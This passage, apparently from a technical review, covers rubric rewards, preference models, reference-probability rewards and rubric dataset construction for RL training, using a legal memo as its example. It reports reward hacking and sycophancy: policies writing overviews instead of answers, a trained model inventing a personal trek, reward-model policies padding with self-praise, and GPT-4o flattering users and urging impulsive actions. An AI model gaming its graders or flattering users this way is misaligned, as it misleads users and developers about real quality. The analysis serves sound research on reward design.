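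The choice of formula matters when a developer uses the scores in other ways. Zhu and colleagues' version of GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation. There, crediting avoided errors would shrink every gap between the roof memos' scores to 10/14 of its size, so tasks with heavy penalties would influence training less than tasks without them. A developer who discards everything below a fixed cut-off of 0.25 would keep the blank page under the second formula.

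Suppose a memo recommends filing but gets nothing else right and relies on the overruled case. It scores −0.2 under the first formula and 0.14 under the second, lower than a blank page in both cases. If the developer raises all negative scores to zero, the first formula gives the memo and the blank page the same score, and training no longer discourages relying on the overruled case in weak memos.

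Rubric items that credit a response for avoiding errors also need careful wording. Gunjal and colleagues say they phrase pitfalls as things the response avoids, but their published examples are inconsistent. One pitfall begins "Does not mention the risks", which describes a mistake, while another says the answer "must not incorrectly assume" something, which describes correct behaviour. Giving both items weights with the same sign would reward one of the two mistakes.

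Neither formula handles the second memo in the table well. The memo relies on the overruled case but still scores above the group's average. Its advantage is therefore +0.39, and GRPO would make memos that rely on that case more likely. In this group, the penalty would have to exceed 6 points before training made the memo less likely.

A veto is the more direct remedy. Huang and colleagues treat the weighted sum as a baseline and let failure on a critical criterion cancel the rest of the score. If relying on the overruled case triggers a veto, the three advantages become about +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71, and training now discourages the second memo. But a thorough memo with one bad authority then scores the same as a blank page. If every memo in the group relies on that case, they all score zero and the policy learns nothing. One mistaken verdict from the grader can also erase a good memo's score.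 Vetoes therefore suit errors that are both serious and easy to detect. To defend against exploited rubrics, Huang and colleagues give zero to any answer that opens by praising the user's question or that praises itself, which a grader can spot without expertise.

### Four premises

The argument for rubric rewards depends on four premises:

1. Quality divides into separate criteria.
2. Each criterion is easier to judge than the whole output.
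3. The weighted sum of the verdicts tracks overall quality.
4. The list is complete enough.

If they hold, GRPO gets a score with many levels, and imperfect answers can still earn partial credit. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, by Ranasinghe, Pakin and O'Malley, gives partial credit as its main argument for using rubrics over a pass-or-fail result or a single overall mark.

**Dividing quality into criteria.** A memo could meet all three positive criteria and still fail as a whole because it buries the advice so deep that the client misses it. A developer can add a criterion such as "makes the urgency of filing clear to a non-lawyer", but a grader has to read the whole memo to judge that, so the new criterion partly brings back the overall judgment that the rubric was meant to replace.

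Training a model on some criteria can also make it worse on others. When Huang and colleagues trained only on creativity and empathy rubrics, scores on two instruction-following benchmarks fell by about 6 points. When they trained only on instruction-following, scores on a test of emotional intelligence fell by 2.2 points. They then trained in stages, starting with instruction-following, which they call a pragmatic measure rather than a definitive solution. The premise is therefore most likely to hold for facts and required steps, which an answer can usually include without getting worse in other ways.

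The premise with the best evidence is that graders do better when they judge one criterion at a time. In one example from Viswanathan and colleagues, the task was to translate a greeting into Spanish. Without a checklist, their grader gave 100 points to both a correct translation and a jumble of several languages. With a checklist, it gave them 95.2 and 0. Gunjal and colleagues tested graders of several sizes on about 3,000 pairs, each a good medical answer and a deliberately worsened copy. Every grader chose the good answer more often with a rubric, and the smaller graders improved most.

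But a criterion may be easy to judge only because someone has already worked out the answer. Judging "States the correct limitation period" is almost as hard as writing the memo unless the criterion also gives the period. The bicarbonate rubric gives the dose, so the grader only has to look for it. This is still useful to the developer, because an expert can settle the question once and a cheap model can then grade thousands of attempts.

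A rubric works less well when experts disagree. Whoever writes the roof rubric has to either pick one start date for the limitation period or ask only that the memo discuss both possible dates. The second option is fairer to the policy being trained, but it gives full marks to a memo that mentions both dates even if its reasoning about which one a court would choose is poor.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that when verdicts are added together, different patterns of verdicts can earn the same reward. A memo that states only the correct limitation period gets 5 points, and so does one that gets the period wrong but cites the controlling case and recommends filing. Few lawyers would call the two memos equally good, but GRPO treats them the same.

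Nobody has shown that developers know how to set rubric weights well. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels from their criteria, the HealthBench score was 38.8 per cent, against 37.2 per cent with the labels. Their fixed weighted sum also did worse than letting the grader form an overall impression from the rubric. Weights may matter little when good answers tend to meet most criteria together, or the weights Gunjal and colleagues chose may have been poor.

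A newer method from Yazdani and colleagues estimates how difficult each criterion is and how well it separates stronger answers from weaker ones, rather than relying on fixed points alone. Examiners analyse test questions in much the same way. The method assumes that all the criteria indicate one underlying quality, so it depends even more on a well-chosen list.

Zhu and colleagues keep the verdicts separate for longer. For each criterion, they measure how much the policy's probability for each token in an answer changes when the policy is given that criterion, then concentrate the credit or blame on the tokens that change most. Training could then reinforce the passage on limitation periods while discouraging the bad citation in the same memo. They report an average gain of 4.2 per cent over ordinary rubric training across their medical and scientific benchmarks.

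**Completeness.** The roof rubric doesn't mention the contractor's email, so a memo that analyses it well earns no points for doing so. This is a specification gap, a part of target quality that the rubric leaves out, and even a perfect grader would reward the wrong thing. Training can lead the policy to drop whatever earns no points. Viswanathan and colleagues found that some of their models began to write an overview of a response instead of the response itself. They added a requirement to every checklist that the answer address the request directly.

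Huang and colleagues report a clearer case, though they don't present it as a failure. One of their style rubrics rewards plain, restrained storytelling that feels authentic, but has no criterion for whether the story is true. When asked when it had felt most alive, the original model replied that it has no such experiences, while the trained model described a solo trek through the Swiss Alps that never happened. A rubric for legal memos with the same gap could reward a convincing account of a case that doesn't exist.

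The natural response is to write longer and more detailed checklists. Gunjal and colleagues scored 37.2 per cent with the full rubric and 34.9 per cent with only the essential criteria, so the additional criteria helped. *RubricHub* presents a dataset of about 110,000 examples and generates progressively more demanding criteria, on the premise that coarse ones limit what a model can learn. But Huang and colleagues found that adding rubrics indiscriminately brought only marginal gains.

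No rubric can cover everything, so every rubric is hackable, like any other practical proxy. A rubric is complete enough if it covers the failures that the trained model will produce. Its writer has to predict these from the mistakes weaker models make today, unless the developer revises the rubric during training.

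## Preferences and reference answers: quality judged by comparison

A partner can pick the better of two finished roof memos without a rubric. If only one memo analyses the contractor's email, she can prefer it for that reason, even if no checklist mentions the email. Several proxies are meant to capture this kind of judgment without spelling out its criteria. Some are trained on people's choices, some measure closeness to an expert's answer, and some count users' approval.

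### Turning choices into scores

GRPO needs a number for each memo, but a choice between two memos gives only their order. Developers usually bridge the gap with the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that each memo has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of a reader preferring memo A to memo B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

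If memo A scores 2 and memo B scores 1, the probability that A is preferred is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

Developers typically build a reward model by replacing a language model's last layer so that it outputs one number instead of probabilities for the next token. They then adjust the model's weights to reduce $-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$ over many pairs that people have compared. If memo A scores 2 and memo B scores 1, the loss is 0.31 if the partner chose A and 1.31 if she chose B. Training on a choice of B would also push the two scores almost three times as hard as training on a choice of A, because the predicted probability of B was only 0.27. After training on enough pairs, the model can score memos that nobody has compared.

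The gap between two scores reflects how consistently readers prefer one memo, which can differ from how much better it is. If every partner prefers the memo that spells the client's name correctly, the model learns a large gap for a small fault. If partners split evenly on a larger question, such as whether to advise suing on a 40 per cent chance of winning, the two memos get equal scores. If 70 in 100 favour suing, the gap is 0.85, and it would be larger at a firm with bolder partners. Chen and colleagues add that a single overall score combines several qualities into one coarse signal. A developer who sees a low score can't tell whether the memo got the law wrong or was dull to read.

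Besides length, a reward model can learn to reward any other trait that tends to appear in chosen answers. A confident memo is easier to act on than a hedged one, and a client who already wants to sue will probably like a memo that agrees. An experienced lawyer with an hour to judge the memos would not be swayed by much of this, but developers need thousands of comparisons and can rarely pay for an hour of a lawyer's time on each.

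### Graders that reason before they choose

A generative grader is a language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a score, whereas a conventional reward model gives only the score. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) built one at Alibaba for creative writing, mostly in Chinese. It reads a request and two answers, writes principles that serve as a small rubric for that request, criticises both answers and scores each from 0 to 10.

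*Writing-Zero* trained a grader using pairs of answers already labelled with the preferred one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet first wrote critiques of 1,000 pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. It gave the first-listed answer the higher score about 60 per cent of the time, so the researchers kept only the 500 pairs on which it agreed with the label in both orders. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on those critiques and then applied reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for scoring the preferred answer higher and −1 for the reverse. The paper describes the resulting grader's scores as verifiable rewards, but a program can verify only that the grader agrees with the label, which itself records someone's subjective preference.

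To train the writing model itself, Jia and colleagues replaced GRPO's advantage calculation with a simpler rule. The program picks one answer from the group at random as a temporary reference, and the grader compares the others with it. An answer that beats the reference gets an advantage of +1, and one that doesn't gets −1. In the GRPO example with four roof memos, if the program picked the vague memo C, memo A would be rewarded and memo D penalised. If it picked memo D, then A, B and C would be rewarded equally, even though C's advice is vague. Random draws even this out over time. The researchers also discard requests with lopsided verdicts, which in a group of 16 means those on which 13 or more agree.

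The grader looked weak when tested on its own, agreeing with the label 57.5 and 54.8 per cent of the time on two in-house sets of writing comparisons, where guessing would get 50. The team's conventional reward model, which had far more training data, scored 64.7 and 62.8. But the grader worked better as a training reward. The policy trained on the conventional model began to produce largely unreadable text, yet it scored 8.87 on the public test WritingBench, above the 8.29 of the policy trained on comparisons. On the team's own test, marked by a separate reward model that tracked human ratings closely, the conventional model's policy scored 2.83 and the comparison-trained policy 3.84. The conventional model's policy also wrote answers that were 45 per cent longer, and the passages in which it explained or praised its own work were seven times as long.

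Here too, the better ranker was the worse reward, as Viswanathan and colleagues found with checklists. However, Jia and colleagues changed both the training algorithm and the grader, so we can't tell which change prevented the collapse. In their human evaluation of two policies trained from a stronger model, people preferred the one trained on comparisons in 28 of 166 cases and the other in 18, with no preference in the remaining 120. That difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence that comparisons kept training stable is therefore stronger than the evidence that they improved the writing.

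A weakness of comparison is that one answer always wins, even when all of them are poor. If all 16 roof memos miss the discovery rule, the grader can still reward the most elegant one. In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) write that the typical risk with pairwise graders is that their results depend on which answers are paired, while the typical risk with graders that score answers one at a time on a continuous scale is that the scores become too close together late in training to distinguish the answers well.

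### The probability of an expert's answer

When an expert has already done the task, a developer can reward closeness to the expert's answer. Counting shared words is a poor measure of closeness. Newer methods calculate how likely the policy is to write the expert's answer after its own reasoning.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, call their version VeriFree. The policy reads a question $x$ and writes its reasoning $z$. The program then inserts the reference answer $y^*$ where the policy's own answer would go, and reads off the probability that the policy gives to it:

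$$R = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(y^*_i \mid x, z, y^*_{<i})$$

The product multiplies the probabilities of the reference's tokens, each conditional on the ones before it. Suppose the question is when the six-year period ends if it runs from handover, and the reference is "March 2026". The policy might give that answer a probability of 0.9 after sound reasoning and 0.05 after an arithmetic error.

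If only one string of text is correct, this reward equals the average reward from exact matching. A program that sampled answers after the sound reasoning and checked each one would award 1 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise. VeriFree gives 0.9 directly, so its training signal is less noisy, and it needs no grader.

The method also trains the policy to write the reference answer, but only in proportion to $R$. Two earlier methods applied this training at full strength regardless of the reasoning. Zhou and colleagues give an example where the reasoning ends with seven apples but the right answer is six. Training at full strength would teach the model to write "6" after an argument for 7.

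An 8-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test in 14 subject categories, rose from 59.8 to 67.2 per cent after training this way. Training with a separate verifier model gave 65.9 per cent. On the law questions, the score rose from 31.4 to 37.3 per cent. But all the training questions had answers of fewer than seven tokens, so none required anything like a memo.

The product in the formula explains why. If the policy gave every token of a 1,000-token memo a probability of 0.9, the reward would be about $10^{-46}$, and one unexpected synonym could cut it tenfold. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, take the mean of the token probabilities instead:

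$$r = \frac{1}{|y^*|} \sum_{i} p_i$$

In their example, the probabilities of a three-token answer are 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. Raising the first to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but moves the mean only from 0.54 to 0.55. They also subtract the score the reference answer gets without any reasoning, so that the reward reflects what the reasoning contributed. When they replaced the mean with the likelihood of the whole sequence, accuracy on TheoremQA, a test of applying theorems to scientific problems, fell from 55.4 to 33.5 per cent. With the mean, their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 53.6 across seven benchmarks, against 49.4 for their reproduction of VeriFree.

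People marked eight answers to each of 100 questions. On the general questions, the probability reward ranked a correct answer above a wrong one about 90 per cent of the time, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of grader errors. The figure was 69 per cent for a trained verifier model and 61 per cent for fixed rules. *NOVER* (2025) bases its reward on perplexity, which is higher when the model gives a text lower probabilities, and is meant for any task that turns one text into another.

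All of this is harder to apply when two good memos share few words. Suppose the reference memo opens with "File now", but the policy's reasoning leads to an equally good memo that starts with the discovery rule. The policy then gives the reference's opening words a low probability, and good reasoning loses points because the memo is structured differently. If the expert thought a court would count from discovery, a defensible argument for counting from handover loses points too.

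Averaging also makes the reward less sensitive to good reasoning in long texts. The program scores each token given the expert's preceding ones, so after "the limitation", the word "period" is almost certain however poor the reasoning was. If good reasoning raises the probability of 20 tokens by 0.5 each in a 1,000-token memo, the reward rises by only 0.01. GRPO enlarges gaps that small, along with any noise of the same size.

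*Checking the Checkers* concludes that probability rewards still give correct paraphrases too little credit, and that the same method scores differently in papers that use different graders for the final evaluation. The obvious remedy for the paraphrase problem is to add more reference answers, but Zhou and colleagues gained only slightly from this, and they tested it in mathematics, where equivalent answers are easy to collect. *DARL* (2026) identifies a more basic assumption behind these methods, that a capable model's own confidence is a sound way to evaluate its output.

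The program replaces the policy's own answer before computing the reward, so the reward also can't reflect how well a memo is written. A muddled memo gets the same reward as a clear one if the reasoning before it was equally good. This hardly matters when the answer is a date, but clear writing is a large part of what the roof client pays for.

### Checkable points from a reference

Another approach does read the output, but looks only for selected words. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, have a language model list the key points of a reference answer and then pick short keywords for each, which together make up about 15 per cent of the text. During training, a program finds those keywords in the policy's answer and compares their order with the order in the reference:

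$$r_{\text{content}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\text{len}\left(\text{LCS}(K^m_{\text{ref}}, K^m_{\text{out}})\right)}{\max\left(\text{len}(K^m_{\text{ref}}),\ \text{len}(K^m_{\text{out}})\right)}$$

$M$ is the number of key points, and $K^m$ is the sequence of keywords found for point $m$. LCS is the longest common subsequence, the longest sequence of keywords that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed.

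Suppose the reference memo's first key point has the keywords "six years", "handover" and "discovery", and the policy uses all three but puts "discovery" before "handover". Two of the three are in order, so the point scores 0.67. If the second point has "file" and "immediately" and the policy writes only "file", that point scores 0.5, and the average is 0.58. Repeating a keyword lengthens the policy's keyword sequence and lowers the score, which discourages the crudest padding.

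The score does not reliably reflect meaning. A memo that says "start proceedings today" gets no credit for the second point, while one that says "do not file immediately" gets full marks. Jiang and colleagues reduce the problem of missed paraphrases by using three references and taking the best match for each point, but this does not stop a memo from getting full marks for the opposite advice.

The other half of the reward comes from short programs, also written by a language model, that check measurable features of style such as length and formatting. Neither half uses a grader, and the researchers report that the method takes 0.71 per cent more computation than assigning random rewards. They argue that fixed rules greatly reduce reward hacking. That is plausible for flattery and self-praise, which the rules don't reward, but a policy could still learn to put the right words in the right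 order without a sound argument connecting them.

### Approval from users

The easiest comparison to collect is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from people who use the product. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It began to withdraw the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI wrote that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions.

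The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and user feedback, and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The account doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, so it is weaker evidence against thumbs-up rewards than people often assume.

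Before launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in a live test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model on the basis of the evaluation and live test results, which it later called the wrong decision. The live test could hardly have caught the problem, because it relied on much the same approval that the new reward signal was encouraging. OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, then restored an earlier version. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations and treat such problems as reasons to block a launch.

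Even a sensible and honest user can approve of a response that doesn't benefit them later. A company director who wants to sue the roofing contractor will probably give a thumbs-up to a memo that says the claim is safe. She may give a lower rating to one that puts the chance of winning at 40 per cent. If she sues and the court counts the time limit for suing from handover, the company loses the case and its legal costs, but by then her rating has been in the training data for years. She couldn't have judged the memo's accuracy because she didn't know the law, which is why she asked for it.

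### How the proxies compare

| Proxy | Assumes | Main cost | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric | The criteria cover what matters | Writing the criteria and grading each answer | Anything not listed |
| Learned preference | The people choosing can recognise quality | Thousands of labelled pairs | Faults they overlooked |
| Pairwise grader | Its verdict doesn't depend on order or surface style | Many comparisons for each prompt | Whether the winner is good enough |
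| Probability of a reference | One answer can stand for all good ones | An expert answer for each task | The answer the policy writes |
| Reward chain | The right words in order indicate the right content | One or more references for each task | Negation and unfamiliar wording |
| User approval | Users can judge quality at once | Little, once a product has users | What happens afterwards |

Jiang and colleagues compared most of these rewards. They trained two sizes of the same base model with GRPO on 10,000 general instructions, changing only the reward. They also trained a copy to imitate the references directly. The scores are averages over five benchmarks of open-ended instruction-following.

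| Training method | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with the reference | 23.8 | 31.6 |
| Imitating the references | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| Probability of the reference | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| Rubric with a model as grader | 28.3 | 37.2 |
| Learned preference model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| Reward chain | 31.1 | 39.8 |

The probability reward, which did very well on short answers, barely beat plain imitation here. Rubrics and learned preferences scored within half a point of each other, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer either. The reward chain clearly scored highest, but it was the researchers' own proposal. Its style checks may also have helped on benchmarks that reward correct formatting. None of the five tests resembles legal or medical work.

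*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of grading stories with the same rubric. In one, the grader gave each story an absolute score. In the other, it compared stories in pairs, and each story's reward was the share of comparisons it won. On the paper's fiction benchmark, the model trained on absolute scores beat the original model 57.5 per cent of the time, while the model trained on comparisons beat it 69.6 per cent of the time. On a second writing benchmark, comparisons raised the win rate from 61.1 to 68.2 per cent but slightly lowered an overall rating.

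Comparisons made much less difference on HealthBench's health conversations. In versions that introduced the criteria gradually, absolute scoring raised the model's result by 13.4 per cent and comparison by 14.6. Motwani and colleagues attribute the contrast to the kind of criterion. A grader can tell whether an answer lists all the side effects of a treatment by reading that answer alone, whereas "clear plot structure" is easier to judge alongside a second story. Comparison also requires more reading, because eight answers form 28 pairs and the grader has to compare every pair on each criterion in use.

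Their explanation suggests using both kinds of judgment on the roof memo. A grader can check the limitation period in a single memo, but it may need to see two memos side by side to decide which makes the urgency of filing clearer to a non-lawyer. Some evaluations of finished professional work use comparison for the same reason. Experts choose between a model's document and a human professional's without knowing which is which.

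## Building the dataset: tasks, source documents and criteria

A training item contains everything a developer needs to set one task and score the answers. For the roof memo, it includes the documents that a junior lawyer would find in the client's file and a scoring standard hidden from the policy.

| Part | For the roof memo | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Advise whether the company can still sue and what it should do now | Policy and grader |
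| Source files | Building contract, handover certificate, report on the leaks, contractor's email | Policy and grader |
| Tools | Search of a legal database as it stood in June 2026 | Policy |
| Criteria | The weighted rubric | Grader |
| Reference answer | An experienced lawyer's memo | Grader |
| Metadata | Jurisdiction, field of law, author, training or test set | Developer |

The database must stay as it was in June 2026, because a later ruling could overturn a case that the rubric rewards. *ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025) handles the same problem by using the date of the article each question came from as its cut-off date.

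Developers can also hide source documents from the policy. Ranasinghe and colleagues pair each question with a passage from a scientific document and a rubric of 5 to 10 criteria. Each criterion has a weight, a description, the elements an answer must include, a scoring guide, expected keywords and a method of verification. The policy gets only the question, while the grader also gets the passage and the rubric. For the roof memo, the policy needs the files because it can't advise on a contract it hasn't read. Only the rubric and the reference answer stay hidden, since a policy that could read the rubric could just write one sentence for each criterion.

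### From a client's file to a training item

**Choosing tasks.** The tasks that are easiest to collect are rarely a fair sample of a job. If a firm's lawyers spend most of their week on leases, a dataset of limitation disputes covers little of their work, however good each item is. Yifei and colleagues took their questions from survey articles, which summarise the research on a topic, and got 7,500 questions in health and medicine but only 55 in economics. They also had a language model rate from 1 to 10 how much good answers to each question might vary, and dropped every question rated above 4. The remaining questions are easier to grade, but such a filter might remove the roof memo, because experienced lawyers could defend either start date.

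**Clearing or inventing documents.** The real roof file is confidential to the client. The developer can ask for permission and remove the names, or pay a lawyer to invent a similar file. Either choice can spoil the task. Moving every date back by two years to disguise the file keeps the intervals the same but could put the handover before a change in the law. Invented files tend to be too tidy. A real one might contain two handover certificates with different dates, and noticing the conflict is part of the work.

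**Writing criteria.** *RubricHub* instructs the models that write its criteria to make each one test a single thing, overlap with no other and be checkable from the answer. The same principles would suit a lawyer writing criteria. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) tells its model to leave trivial details and specific results that nobody could have predicted out of the criteria. For the roof memo, a criterion requiring "a 60 per cent chance of success" would only test whether the policy guessed the partner's number.

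Another lawyer should review the rubric before seeing how its author marked any memos. Yifei and colleagues asked their experts whether a criterion was unclear, hard to judge, mistaken or just a rewording of the question, and how much worse an answer would be without it. These questions would make a good review form. A reviewer of the roof rubric would probably notice that it has no criterion about the contractor's email, and add one worth 2 points.

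**Trial runs.** The developer next has a model write perhaps 16 memos, and the grader scores them. Lawyers read the highest-scoring memos and any whose scores look odd. If a memo gets full marks despite advising the client to wait for the contractor's reply, the rubric needs a penalty for that advice. If no memo cites the controlling case, the database may not contain it.

**Removing ties.** Developers often remove items on which all answers get the same score, since these add nothing to GRPO training. But a tie may mean that the rubric is too coarse to separate memos of different quality, in which case a better criterion would make the item usable. Removing ties before training also helps only for a while, because more appear during training. In *ConRub-Med*, a project on medical questions, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that exact ties rose from 2.8 per cent of answer groups in the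 first pass through the data to 7.7 per cent in the third. In 85 per cent of the tied groups in the third pass, every answer had full marks.

**Holding items out.** The developer keeps some items for testing. Every task based on the roof file should go in the same set, because a policy that has trained on drafting a letter about the same leaks has already practised the limitation point. Ranasinghe and colleagues use 70 per cent of their items for training, 15 per cent for validation and 15 per cent for testing. They split the questions at random, so two questions from the same document could end up in different sets. Goel and colleagues tested partly on preprints from August and September 2025, which they say appeared after the release of the models they studied.

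### Expert time and pay

OpenAI is looking for a lawyer to teach its models what good legal work looks like, according to Lenta.ru's *OpenAI отправилась на поиски способного натренировать ИИ юриста* (2026), a Russian summary of a Business Insider report published on 1 December. The lawyer would devise tasks, judge the results and work with technical staff, and needs to understand tasks that call for judgement as well as those that only require accurate facts. The job pays $284,000 to $315,000 a year plus equity. The hire would support Astra for Law, a version of the company's GPT-6.2 Astra model set up for legal research. OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* describes law as a research priority with its own team of researchers.

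For someone who works 2,000 hours a year, that salary comes to about $140 to $160 an hour. Yifei and colleagues paid $25 an hour to 31 annotators, nearly all of them doctoral students, and asked them only to check a sample of a model's output. Goel and colleagues used experts only at the end of the project, when 25 people in machine learning compared the plans a model wrote for 100 research goals before and after training. Three people judged the plans for each goal, and each had 45 minutes per goal, which adds up to 225 hours.

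Having experts write everything costs far more. Suppose two lawyers together spend three hours on each item at $150 an hour, or $450 an item. A dataset the size of *ConRub-Med* (5,166 questions) would then cost about $2.3 million, and one the size of *RubricHub* (about 110,000) nearly $50 million. Even at $25 an hour, the larger one would cost more than $8 million. The three hours are a guess, but costs on this scale explain why models wrote the criteria for both datasets.

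### Letting models write the criteria

| Dataset | Where the criteria come from | Size | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RubricHub* | Several models' lists, merged and made harder | About 110,000 questions | HealthBench score of 66.2, against 60.9 for criteria that one model wrote directly |
| *ConRub-Med* | Points on which three models agree | 5,166 questions, 49,046 criteria | HealthBench-Hard score of 32.7, against 26.0 for the best single model's criteria |
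| *ResearchQA* | Survey articles and a model's own knowledge | 21,400 questions, 160,000 criteria | Experts thought about 85 per cent of criteria deserved at least a sentence in the answer |
| Goel and colleagues | Research papers | Over 13,000 training goals from machine learning papers and preprints, plus a medical set | Experts rated 84 per cent of criteria necessary |
| Ranasinghe and colleagues | Scientific and technical documents | About 100,000 questions | Score on unseen questions rose from 26.1 to 71.7 per cent |

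In *RubricHub*, several strong models each write criteria for a question while looking at a sample answer, and a model merges their lists. A model then reads two high-scoring answers and adds criteria that distinguish exceptional answers from excellent ones. Questions on writing and medicine have more than 30 criteria on average, although the project recommends no more than 25.

*RubricHub* also rewrote the criteria for the questions used in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al.). Training on the new criteria gave a HealthBench score of 62.1, compared with 47.7 for the old ones. Much of the gain may come from using newer models to write the criteria. When GPT-5.1 wrote criteria for *RubricHub*'s own medical questions without any of the paper's special steps, training on them still gave a score of 60.9.

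*ConRub-Med* keeps only the criteria that three models all propose. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each write 20 to 30 criteria for a question. A fourth model removes criteria that are wrong or contradict the reference answer, groups the rest by meaning and keeps only the groups to which all three models contributed. In a test on only 17 questions, two medical experts who didn't know which method had produced which list each rated 99.3 per cent of the resulting criteria clinically relevant. For lists from a single model, their figures were 86.8 and 86.0 per cent. However, training on the agreed criteria lowered the policy's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, to 45.3 per cent, while policies trained on a single model's criteria stayed above 80.

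Published documents can supply the expertise instead. In *ResearchQA*, a model turns a section of a survey article into a question and a reference answer. It writes one set of criteria from the question and answer and another from the question alone, then merges them and keeps the best eight. Goel and colleagues have a model read a research paper, describe the problem its authors faced, and write a reference plan and 15 criteria, which another model cuts to ten. During training, the grader checks the part of a plan relevant to each criterion against seven general guidelines, such as whether it is specific and free of overlooked flaws. It gives credit for a criterion only if it finds no violation.

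Both kinds of standard were useful. A small policy scored 29.7 per cent when trained with both, 20.9 without the specific criteria and 19.8 without the guidelines. Keeping only the best of up to three candidate items per paper added 0.9 points, about the margin of error. Training made the model's plans more thorough but also more complicated. In the final study, experts preferred the trained model's plans in 70 per cent of comparisons but judged them the more feasible choice in only 36 per cent.

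Ranasinghe and colleagues give a statistical argument for having several criteria. Suppose the grader's error on each criterion is independent and has variance $\tau^2$. The variance of the error in the total score is then

$$\frac{\tau^2}{M_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$. The three positive criteria in the roof rubric have weights of 5, 3 and 2, so $M_{\text{eff}}$ is 100/38, or about 2.6. Adding the reviewer's 2-point criterion on the email raises it to 3.4, so the total becomes less noisy. But if the grader is too generous to confident writing on every criterion, its errors are not independent and don't average out.

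Their large gain on unseen questions is hard to interpret because the same model graded the answers in training and in the test, and neither people nor a second grader checked its grades. The score on GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key, rose from 24.2 to 32.3 per cent. This is better evidence, although it comes from a single training run. The scheme has no negative weights, so a confident wrong guess about the hidden passage scores no lower on that criterion than a statement that the answer is unknown.

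*ConRub-Med* penalizes wrong guesses by having the grader choose between three verdicts. A correct point earns +1, a missing one 0 and a wrong one −1, and the reward is the average. A roof memo that gets the limitation period and the controlling case right but wrongly tells the client to wait scores (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or one-third. With yes-or-no verdicts it would score two-thirds. Switching to three verdicts raised the HealthBench-Hard score from 32.7 to 36.4.

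In *RubricHub*, adding penalties lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2, which seems to contradict this result. The different forms of penalty may explain the discrepancy. *RubricHub* used separate criteria describing mistakes, and the team attributes the drop to graders' poor accuracy with such criteria. The grader in *ConRub-Med* decides whether the answer contradicts a description of correct content, which may be easier. The two projects also used different models and questions, so this explanation needs a direct test.

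Zhu, Xia and colleagues also tried to learn from ties. When all eight answers to a question earned the same reward, they prompted the grader to compare the answers in pairs, and they trained on a preference only if it held in both orders. With this addition, the HealthBench-Hard score rose to 39.0 and the IFEval score recovered from 44.4 to 74.7. But the comparisons affected only 90 of roughly 15,500 groups of answers, so they are unlikely to have caused the 30-point recovery. With one training run per version, chance differences between runs could account for much of it.

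### Whether expert criteria are worth the cost

Experts approve of machine-written criteria when they inspect them, but that doesn't show whether experts would have written better ones. According to Zhu, Xia and colleagues, the RubricBench benchmark found a persistent gap between experts' criteria and those of models. *RubricRAG* (2026) adds that detailed criteria written by people for a single question identify the good answer better than coarser ones do. That supports writing criteria for each question, but it doesn't show whether people or models should write them.

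The most direct test is still the small HealthBench experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, in which human-written criteria did about 3 points better than criteria a model wrote unaided. Expertise therefore seems to help, but a reference answer supplied it about as well as human-written criteria did.

*ResearchQA* compares criteria drawn from survey articles, from a model's own knowledge and from both. For all three types, experts thought that leaving out the point would make an answer worse about 70 per cent of the time. But 11 per cent of the criteria from the model's own knowledge were empty, mistaken or unclear, the highest rate of the three, and some named papers that don't exist. In a legal dataset, a criterion like that could reward the policy for citing an invented case.

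These results favour using experts to write or check reference answers, verify authorities and settle disputed points, while a model drafts the criteria. The evidence for this division of work is strongest in medicine, where most of the training experiments took place. Legal work depends more on jurisdiction and on documents that models have never seen, so criteria written by lawyers could be more useful there.

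### Whose standards enter the data

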